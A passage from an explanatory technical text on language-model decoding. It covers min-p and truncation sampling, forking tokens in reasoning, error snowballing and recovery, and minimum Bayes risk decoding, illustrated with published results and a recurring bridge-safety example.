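This happens on the bridge question. The first token has an entropy of 1.01, the same as a choice among equally likely options with a probability of 0.36 each. "Yes" has a probability of 0.40, which is closer to 0.36 than the 0.45 for "No". With a required total of 0.4, locally typical sampling keeps only "Yes", so the verdict is always "safe", while nucleus sampling always gives "unsafe".

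Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced, ties the threshold to the most probable token:

keep x if p(x) ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the top token and p_base is a setting, usually 0.05 to 0.1. With p_base at 0.1, the threshold is 0.00095 in the flat case and 0.095 in the peaked one, so the rule keeps exactly the suitable tokens in both. On the bridge question it keeps all three first tokens, because "Not" is a third as probable as "No".

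Min-p is meant for high temperatures. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the next word in a sentence about rainbows is "light", with a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 lowers that to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling then keeps many alternatives, including "water" and "a", and gives "light" 38.2%. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", and gives "light" 80.9%. If the decoder applies temperature first, min-p filters less strictly as temperature rises, because a token survives when its original probability is at least p_base^T times that of the top token. With p_base at 0.1 and a temperature of 3, a token needs only a thousandth of the top token's original probability.

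### The dispute over min-p

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, chose the min-p paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Nguyen and colleagues had tested the rule on graduate science questions (GPQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). These are the percentages of correct answers for Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Temperature | Science, nucleus | Science, min-p | Mathematics, nucleus | Mathematics, min-p |
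|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p scores much higher above a temperature of 1, but both methods do best at 0.7, where they are about equal. The science questions have four options each, so a score near 25% is no better than guessing. At high temperatures, min-p seems mainly to have kept the model's answers readable.

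Nguyen and colleagues also had 54 people rate stories from Llama 3 70B, and concluded that min-p was better than nucleus sampling in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and disagreed. The original paper had left out the scores for ordinary temperature sampling, a third of the total, and Nguyen and colleagues added them to their table after the critics pointed this out. Schaeffer and colleagues then compared min-p with each of the other two methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures, using the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of the twelve comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for running twelve tests.

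The original analysis had pooled all settings, including nucleus sampling with p = 0.1. This setting is nearly greedy search, and raters scored its stories as low as 1.83 out of 10 for diversity.

Another weakness of the ratings is that they covered only three stories per condition. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 appeared twice, since it has no truncation setting to vary, and its two sets of stories scored 7.55 and 7.96 for quality. That difference is larger than min-p's lead over nucleus sampling at the same temperature (8.02 against 7.67), so the choice of stories alone could have produced such a lead.

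In a second human study, Nguyen and colleagues changed the task, the scoring guide and the settings, and applied temperature before truncation instead of after. They say this study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the mathematics test with nine models, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. Because a method can look better when its developers have tried more settings, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules. With the prompt format that Nguyen and colleagues recommended, min-p did better than the others for two of twelve models. According to Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, the reanalysis began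 with a doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p and concluded that he could make any sampler win by choosing which results to show.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare methods at the same temperature. Nguyen and colleagues defend doing so because users often pick a temperature first. Min-p is probably the better choice for someone who needs a temperature of 2, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence that it occasionally helps at high temperatures. Someone free to choose every setting has little reason to expect better results from min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest, less confidently, that all samplers perform about equally when tuned equally, but they say this needs more research.

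### Human words that truncation removes

Garcés Arias and colleagues tested how often a truncated decoder could have written what people wrote, whereas the usual test judges the decoder's own output. Using the five models with which they had ranked human word choices, they checked whether truncation would have kept each token in 5,261 passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. They call the human choices that truncation would have removed the "truncation blind spot".

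| Rule | Human tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 5.6% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 28.7% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 15.6% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

If a cutoff rule excludes 8% of the tokens in a text and the exclusions are independent, a decoder could reproduce only about 19% of 20-token sentences in full. In practice the exclusions may cluster, so the true share could be quite different.

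These cutoffs mostly remove words that carry meaning. In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three sizes of GPT-2, top-k sampling with k = 10 removed 42.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, but only 12.0% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". With k = 50, the figures were 24.4% and 2.7%. A writer has many more options for a verb than for a preposition, so the verb is more likely to rank low.

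A strict rule will inevitably remove some words people would use, because even a perfect model would spread its probability over more good words than the rule keeps. In one analysis, the share of human tokens removed closely matched the share of probability removed. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, for example, discarded about 8% of the probability and 8.8% of the human tokens. This seems to conflict with the claim that models give the tail too much probability in total, since people used the removed tokens about as often as the models predicted. But a model can give the tail the right total and still favor the wrong tokens within it. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the match doesn't prove the models' probabilities are accurate, and some of the passages were probably in the training data.

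Epsilon sampling, which removes every token below a fixed probability, can exclude fewer human-written tokens than nucleus sampling. With a floor of 0.0003, it excluded 4.2% of them and kept 91 candidates on average, while nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 excluded 8.8% and kept 86. A fixed floor lets the candidate set grow when many words are plausible. Locally typical sampling excluded the same share as nucleus sampling at matching settings, and 54.9% at its strictest setting. Garcés Arias and colleagues didn't test min-p.

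### Detectable text and good text

Cutting off unlikely words might make machine text easier to recognise. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this by generating about 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 decoding settings. They trained simple classifiers to separate these texts from human writing using only the average log probability per token and the variety of short word sequences. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

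The average detection score was about 0.97. Text from beam search was the easiest to detect, at 0.997, while nucleus sampling scored 0.956 and top-k 0.948. Raising p in nucleus sampling from 0.6 to 0.95 lowered the score from 0.978 to 0.935. A classifier trained only on GPT-2 text detected text from the five newer models almost as well as classifiers trained on each of them.

It is less certain that removing unlikely words causes this. When Garcés Arias and colleagues generated new text with epsilon sampling at a floor of 0.0003, the main classifier's score fell by 0.14 for Qwen2-7B, as they had predicted, but rose by 0.01 for GPT-2. The software's defaults also added truncation to some of the main experiment's settings, so the experiment's comparisons between rules are only approximate.

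Text that was harder to detect wasn't reliably better. Across 300 texts with human quality ratings, the correlation between quality and the estimated probability of machine authorship was 0.097, too small to distinguish from zero. Beam search had the lowest average rating, 2.00 out of 5. Contrastive search, which penalises candidates that would make the text repetitive, produced some of the least detectable text but averaged 2.30, compared with 3.26 for human writing. The classifiers measure predictability and variety, and nonsense can match human text on both. A writer's unusual verb can be as improbable as a random word, so a rule based on probability alone will keep both or remove both.

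### How much newer models need truncation

Truncation can help a small model substantially. At temperature 1, Mistral 7B solved 17.5% of Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics problems without truncation and 27.7% with nucleus sampling. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 without truncation did slightly better, at 29.6%, and doing both raised the score to 36.1%, so truncation still helped at the lower temperature. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, gained less on the science questions, where nucleus sampling raised its score at temperature 1 from 31.3% to 34.4%.

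Truncation may be unnecessary for stories at ordinary temperatures. Raters gave Llama 3 70B's stories at temperature 1 an average quality score of 7.96 without truncation, 7.67 with nucleus sampling and 8.02 with min-p. These averages are effectively equal, given how much the scores varied between sets of stories. If truncation doesn't improve quality, it is hard to justify losing the less common verbs and nouns, or a minority answer such as "Not" on the bridge question.

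All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Better training since then has probably reduced the probability that models give to bad tokens at each step, but reasoning models also write much longer texts. If bad tokens had 0.01% of the probability at each step, a 10,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The harm depends on whether the model can recover. A strange adjective in a story may do no harm, but a wrong digit early in a calculation can make all the later steps wrong.

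## How one chosen word can settle the rest of an answer

A wrong digit can cause more errors later in a calculation because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. Models learn to predict text that fits what came before, so later tokens tend to be consistent with earlier ones, even when those are wrong.

On the bridge question, an "unsafe" verdict has a probability of 0.60 before the reply begins. The first token settles the verdict, because the probability becomes 1 after "No" or "Not" and 0 after "Yes". "Yes" is a forking token, meaning that replacing it with a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. Replacing "No" with "Not" changes the wording but not the verdict.

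### Resampling an answer at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for forking tokens in answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate one base answer with greedy search. At each position, record up to ten of the most probable tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
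2. For each recorded token, keep the base answer up to that position, add the token and let the model complete the text 30 times.
3. Have a second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extract the final answer from each completion.

They then combined the completions into a distribution over final answers at each position t:

share of an answer at t = Σ p(w | text before t) × share of that answer after w

where the sum runs over the recorded tokens w. If this distribution jumps from one position to the next, the token chosen there made a large difference. To separate real jumps from noise, they used a statistical model that divides the series into segments and estimates how many abrupt breaks it contains, called change points.

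One base answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so the samples were small. Each task had 30 items, except HotpotQA, which had about 18 at each of three difficulty levels.

| Task | Answers with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
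| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| StoryCloze (a story with one of two given endings) | 7% | 0.27 |
| CoinFlip (a simple yes-or-no puzzle) | 0% | 0.20 |

Survival is the chance of sampling along the whole base answer without drawing a token that would greatly shift the final answers. For a question with two possible answers, "greatly" means by about 42 percentage points. Survival can be low even when the base answer has no change point. None of CoinFlip's base answers contained an abrupt shift, but sampling would usually have drawn at least one token that greatly shifted the final answers. Each such token is improbable, but the chances add up over a long text.

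The 43% for MMLU comes from only 30 items, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. The weighting may also have exaggerated some of the jumps. Sampled completions already occur in proportion to their probability, but Bigelow and colleagues describe also weighting each one by its string probability, so a few very probable completions can dominate a batch of 30. On the bridge question, this double counting would raise the share of "safe" replies from 0.40 to 0.625.

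### Certainty at the end of an answer

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Completions from the first part of the base answer most often ended with Robin Tunney, the correct answer. Then the decoder chose "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and nearly all later completions ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The base answer then credited her with a film she wasn't in. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the final answers were completely different.

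A confidence estimate from the first token of that answer would be about 40%, and one from the last token about 100%. The second figure is misleading because it depends on everything already written, including the false claim. It shows that the earlier text makes any other ending unlikely, not that the earlier text was probable or true. In the bridge example, "it is" has a probability of 0.90 after "Yes", though "Yes" itself had only 0.40. Sampling several complete answers from the start, as Kuhn and colleagues did to measure uncertainty, would show that the model's answers disagree.

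Some forks came at less obvious places. In one mathematics answer, the text after "weekly consumption" could continue with an opening bracket or with "by". The bracket made $3,528 the most likely final answer, and "by" made it $504. The correct answer, $21, had been the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through. In a physics answer, the model wrote an equation that came to 8.9 but gave the result as 9.8. The token "9" had a 54% probability there, and "8" had 29%.

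Such cases were not typical. In most answers without a change point, the model favored the same final answer throughout. Bigelow and colleagues had expected most of the probable replacement words to change only how the text was worded.

### Defending a wrong first word

A model can also produce false claims to support a wrong start. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three kinds of yes-or-no questions, 500 of each. The models had to say whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

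ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time and GPT-4 95.7% of the time. Answering these questions takes many steps of reasoning, but a model has to produce its first token in a single pass through the network. The models were often wrong, and they followed each wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and then explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it doesn't.

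Zhang, Press and colleagues call this snowballing, where an early error leads to further errors that the model would not otherwise make. In separate sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87% of its own. Missing knowledge therefore does not fully explain these errors.

The prime-number questions are weaker evidence than the other two sets. A model that tended to answer "No" would wrongly deny that a number is prime and then correctly deny that a supposed factor divides it. For senators and flights, the models had to switch from a wrong "Yes" to a correct "No". Accuracy across the three sets was also below the 50% expected from random guessing, at 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a tendency to start with one particular word could produce scores this low. The scores therefore don't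 measure accuracy on yes-or-no questions in general.

Asking the models to think step by step delayed the verdict and greatly improved accuracy. They made no errors on senators, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. But when GPT-4 did answer wrongly, about 95% of cases contained snowballed claims, because a mistake in an early step can lead to more mistakes later, just as a wrong first word can. Changing the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 barely helped. Top-k and nucleus sampling narrow the choice of first token, so the researchers expected them only to make an immediate verdict more likely. Beam search might help by keeping an opening that doesn't yet commit to an answer, but OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

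### Better answers behind less probable first tokens

If the most probable first token leads to a hasty answer, a less probable one may lead to a better answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) tested this by starting a separate answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continuing each with greedy search.

When asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price, PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, answered $60 with greedy search. When its answer started instead with "We", the tenth most probable first token, it worked through the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64. Asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model answered "odd" with greedy search, but wrote "1964, an even year" when it started from the fourth most probable token.

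To choose among the ten answers, Wang and Zhou measured how far the model's top token led the second one:

Δ = average of (p₁ − p₂) over the tokens of the final answer

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens. For the glasses, Δ was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for the worked one. A majority vote would have failed, since most of the ten answers gave $60.

String probability was also a poor way to choose among answers. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, choosing the most probable of the ten answers solved 37%, compared with 44% for greedy search and 72% for choosing by Δ. On the whole test, Wang and Zhou's method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version trained to follow instructions. Ordinary sampling with a vote over ten answers reached only 40.6%, because most samples still began with an immediate answer.

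Certainty at the end of an answer was useful here. Δ is high when the text determines the final answer, and in school mathematics such text usually contains a calculation, which is often right. But Δ can't detect a false premise, so the Mia Sara answer would probably have scored well too, even though its certainty was misleading.

Wang and Zhou also tried switching to alternative tokens at later positions. In another arithmetic problem, where the correct answer was 8, a later switch was much less likely to correct the answer once the model had begun with "5". In the birth-year task, later switches often worked because the model could still write the year before giving its final answer.

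Newer models usually reason before answering, but their first tokens can still matter. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) changed only the opening of the reasoning, using "Okay,", "Let" or "To", and found large differences in length and accuracy on several mathematics tests. Later in the text, a model can also choose a common word over one that leads to a better continuation. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct chose a comma, a full stop or "The" and then left out part of the problem. When the model's general preference for frequent tokens was reduced, it instead chose "invited", "one" or "Each", which had ranked second or third, and reached the right answer. The examples were selected and the adjustment applied to the whole text, so they don't prove that the one token made the difference.

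### Finding the forks in long reasoning

Resampling every token takes too much computation when reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, so researchers often look for tokens with high entropy instead. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was almost certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to that of a coin toss. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", while the most certain often completed a word or a formula.

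Wang and colleagues then set one temperature for the most uncertain 20% of tokens and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy more at the uncertain tokens. Raising it worked much better there than at the other tokens, where it could produce nonsense. They also trained models with reinforcement learning on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Qwen3-8B did about as well as when trained on all tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

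Wang and colleagues call all high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but entropy can also be high where the likely next tokens differ only in phrasing. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) directly measured how the share of correct completions changed over the course of a solution. For one AIME solution by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, it generated 16 completions from each of 128 line breaks. The share changed by at least 25 percentage points at only eight of them. An entropy-based rule selected ten places, including six where every completion was already correct.

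It worked better to interrupt the reasoning at each line break, prompt for a final answer and look for sudden changes in the probabilities of the answer's first token. Ten places chosen this way captured 3.6 times as much of the change in accuracy. That solution is only one example, but in tests with four models, entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks at random.

Other evidence gives more support to using entropy to find forks. Zhou and colleagues got more varied final answers by rewriting from sudden rises in entropy than from other positions. They look for rises because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. A proof, for example, may involve an early choice between induction and contradiction, after which most tokens only carry out the chosen approach. High entropy seems to suggest where a fork might be, but resampling is needed to confirm it.

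Forks can occur at mathematical symbols as well as at words like "however". *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used the model's confidence to choose branching points, and the most common tokens at those points were variables, digits and signs such as "=" and "−". On one AIME test, 83% of the branching points fell within or just after a key reasoning step. A minus sign is usually predictable, but when it isn't, choosing it can change the result.

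### How often models recover

A reasoning model can write "Wait" and reconsider. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that when two small reasoning models began a step with "Wait", they went on to review their work more than 90% of the time. But a review doesn't always find the mistake.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) took models' reasoning and inserted distracting text a fifth as long as the reasoning itself. All five models tested did worst when the distraction came at the start, perhaps because they had no sound reasoning of their own to return to. R1-Llama-8B solved 65.5% of the problems in that case, 81.5% when the distraction came a fifth of the way in and 93.0% when it came four-fifths of the way in. OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 89.0% with the distraction at the start and at least 95.5% when it came later.

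Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much poorer recovery. They wrote the start of a model's reply and had the model continue it, a technique called prefill. The inserted text included reasoning about an unrelated question and wrong solutions to the question asked. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original level. Models of up to 70 billion parameters easily recognized unrelated reasoning when asked to judge it, but often continued it when it was placed in their own replies.

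Larger models did no better. When the prefill was the first tenth of an unrelated solution, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that it had continued solving the unrelated problem in 28. It rechecked its work in 29, but only the details. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to wrong solutions helped considerably, but accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

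Models may recover from inserted text more or less easily than from their own mistakes. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) measured recovery from errors that models made in their own reasoning. It repeatedly prompted for an answer partway through, then let the model reason for another 256 tokens. If the wrong answer had stayed the same over recent checks, Qwen3 corrected it in 10.3% of continuations and a DeepSeek model in 5.4%. If the answer had been changing, the rates were 31.3% and 27.9%. The models may correct more errors if they reason for longer. The figures also don't show that keeping the same answer makes it harder to correct, since harder problems could make models both repeat a wrong answer and fail to correct it.

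Recovery also varies by task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models on attempts that contained a detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered two to three times as often, though they still recovered only 23.0% of the time on one set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

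Suppose the bridge is unsafe, and a model that begins with "Yes" can keep reasoning before it gives a final verdict. If it corrects itself 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong verdict falls only from 0.40 to 0.36. If it corrects itself 80% of the time, the chance falls to 0.08.

Resampling from an earlier point in an answer can correct an error that continuing would not. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) returned to the last valid step before an error and sampled new continuations. Some failed attempts could still reach the correct answer from there, while others kept failing. In the original bridge example, no continuation of "Yes" gives a warning, but six in ten replies sampled from the beginning do.

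## Choosing by meaning: minimum Bayes risk decoding

Six in ten replies sampled from the beginning of the bridge example are warnings, but each of the five different warnings is less probable than "Yes, it is". A decoder that compares only string probabilities treats the five warnings as unrelated. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the replies with one another instead, so it can count two wordings of the same advice as support for each other.

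### Wordings that compete for probability

The difference between wording and meaning first caused problems in multiple-choice tests. Researchers often tested a base model by computing the probability of each option's exact wording and taking the most probable option as the model's answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a correct answer that isn't listed. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong option made of more common words can score higher. In another example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability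 than "Canada".

Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Their remedy is to ask how much the question raises the probability of an option:

score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short string such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral prompt, while "Puddle" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is the more probable answer after the question, but its probability is only 20 times as high as after the neutral prompt, while that of "Whirlpool bath" is 1,000 times as high. The logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after the question and its probability after the neutral prompt is called pointwise mutual information (PMI).

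These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 model on five of the tests:

| Test | Highest probability | Highest average log probability per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
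| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, PMI was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the datasets. It did badly on HellaSwag, where many wrong options are strange sentences in themselves. Dividing by a sentence's general probability removes the evidence that it is strange.

To test whether competition between wordings explained the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. In the original version, the model chooses whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The reversed version compares how probable "the bar closed" is after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The model now scores the same words for both options, so no wording has an advantage. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20.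 In the reversed version, the log probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

The overall results fit the explanation less well than that example does. If competition between wordings had been holding the models back, plain probability should have done better on the reversed questions. It did better for four of the eight model sizes, worse for three and the same for one, and the largest model's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions were phrased less naturally, which could hide a gain.

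### When more probability on the options doesn't help

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out the most that competition between wordings could affect the result. They subtract the total probability of the listed options from 1. The remainder is the most that other wordings could have taken. If it is smaller than the top option's lead over the second, moving all of it to the second option wouldn't change the result. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the lead is 0.20, so competition could not have changed the answer.

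The bridge question fails this test. If the options are "Yes, it is" and "No, it isn't", their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.15. Other wordings share the remaining 0.49, which is more than the lead of 0.21. They could therefore reverse the answer, and grouping the replies by verdict does reverse it.

A simple change to the prompt nearly removes the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options with letters, gave one worked example and had the model answer with a letter. All six models they tested then put close to 100% of their probability on the options. For models trained further to follow instructions, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers when the prompt included the options and two examples.

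Accuracy didn't always rise too. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the strongest models in the study, accuracy closely tracked the probability on the options. For OPT 30B and the smallest GPT-3 model in the study, both base models, accuracy tended to fall as that probability rose. On the MMLU exam questions, showing the models the options without the question raised the probability on the options from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised that probability by only another 3 points but raised accuracy by 12. The model can learn which wordings are acceptable from the options alone, but it needs the question to identify the right one.

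PMI helped whenever the prompt didn't list the options, but usually lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that an answer that fits many different questions has a high probability under the neutral prompt, so PMI lowers its score even when it is correct. They recommend PMI for base models without listed options, and lettered options without PMI for models trained to follow instructions.

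Neither remedy works for an ordinary reply, because there is no list of options to score.

### How MBR decoding chooses

MBR decoding needs a utility function, u(y, h), which gives a score to reply h on the assumption that y is the ideal reply. Nobody knows the ideal reply, so the method lets the model's own distribution stand in for it. The expected utility of a candidate h is

U(h) = Σ p(y) × u(y, h)

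where the sum runs over all possible replies y. The decoder returns the candidate with the highest expected utility. "Bayes risk" is the statistician's name for the same quantity expressed as an expected loss, so minimising risk and maximising expected utility come to the same thing.

On the bridge question, three simple utility functions give a score of 1 when two replies match in some respect and 0 when they don't:

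| Reply | Identical text | Same first token | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three "No" replies | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Yes, it is | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Yes, for now | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Each of the two "Not" replies | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If only identical replies count as equal, a reply's expected utility is its string probability, and the decoder returns "Yes, it is". Eikema and Aziz note that this makes MAP decoding a special case of MBR decoding. MAP decoding is the right rule when only an exact match has value. If replies with the same first token count as equal, the decoder returns a reply starting with "No", the same first token that greedy search picks. If replies with the same verdict count as equal, all five warnings tie for the highest expected utility, 0.60, and the decoder can return any of them.

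The tie breaks if identical texts score 1 and different wordings of the same verdict get partial credit, c. A "No" reply then has an expected utility of 0.15 + 0.45c, and "Yes, it is" has 0.36 + 0.04c. The decoder chooses a "No" reply if c is above about 0.51. At c = 0.5, "No" scores 0.375 and "Yes, it is" scores 0.38, so the decoder outputs the reply that the bridge is safe.

For real texts the sum has far too many terms, so the decoder works from samples:

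1. Draw N complete texts by unaltered sampling.
2. Score each text against every sample with the utility function.
3. Average the scores for each text.
4. Return the text with the highest average.

The decoder uses the same samples as candidates and as pseudo-references, which stand in for the ideal reply. Suppose ten draws on the bridge question give "Yes, it is" four times, "No, stay off" twice and each of the other four warnings once. If the decoder compares replies by verdict, every warning scores 0.6 and "Yes, it is" scores 0.4. The decoder keeps duplicates in the list because the calculation uses a text's frequency to estimate its probability.

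### The first test in translation

A thousand sampled translations are often all different, so counting copies can't identify a best one. Eikema and Aziz argued that the samples still have much in common. If one sample is empty, it appears about as often as any other, but it shares no words with the rest, so its average score when compared with them is very low under nearly any utility function.

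They tested MBR decoding with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR, the overlap measure mentioned earlier, as the utility function. They also used METEOR to score the results against human translations. The last column shows the score they would get by using the human translation to pick the best of the 30 samples.

| Translation | Average single sample | Beam search | MBR | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
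| German and English, both directions | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| English to Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Nepali to English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| Sinhala to English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

MBR decoding scored much higher than a single sample in all six translation directions. Compared with beam search, it scored clearly higher when translating into Nepali and Sinhala, slightly lower when translating from them, and clearly lower for German. Its average score was 28.8, against 28.6 for beam search. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show that the method is better than beam search, because MBR decoding chose texts by the same measure used to grade them.

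In a follow-up, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) found that MBR decoding kept improving as the number of samples rose from 30 to 405, both on the measure they used as the utility function and on BLEU, which they didn't optimise. Beam search, by contrast, gets worse when the beam is very wide. MBR decoding benefits from a larger sample because the averages are estimated more accurately, and an odd text that enters the pool can't be chosen unless others resemble it.

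The amount of computation also rises, because comparing 405 texts with one another takes 164,025 comparisons per sentence. Eikema and Aziz found that the numbers of candidates and pseudo-references can differ. With 1,005 candidates and 100 pseudo-references, they needed 100,500 comparisons and got better translations. They also tried discarding most candidates with a faster utility function before scoring the rest with a slower one.

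Candidates can come from any decoder, including beam search, but the pseudo-references have to be unaltered samples. When Eikema and Aziz used nucleus samples or beam search outputs as pseudo-references, the averages diverged from the model's own expected utility. In the bridge example, if the pseudo-references came from the text-level sharpening described earlier, which squares every string's probability, "safe" would hold 0.625 of the total and win the comparison by verdict.

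### Learned utility functions and professional raters

Overlap measures undervalue good paraphrases. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) instead used BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. BLEURT compares two texts and can give a high score even when their words and sentence structure differ.

One of their examples is a German sentence saying that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage". Beam search translated the phrase literally as "with announcement", and the model gave its output a log probability of −2.82. The human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and their sentences scored −18.1 and −18.74.

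Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence and had professional translators mark the errors in the output. A major error counted 5 points, a minor one 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. These are the average scores per sentence for English to German:

| Method | Error score (lower is better) | Average log probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.39 | −38.0 | 31.5 |
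| Beam search, width 4 | 2.03 | −11.5 | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | −11.2 | 34.7 |
| MBR with chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 2.14 | −13.2 | 34.2 |
| MBR with YiSi (similarity of word vectors) | 2.45 | −11.4 | 34.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.57 | −18.7 | 29.2 |
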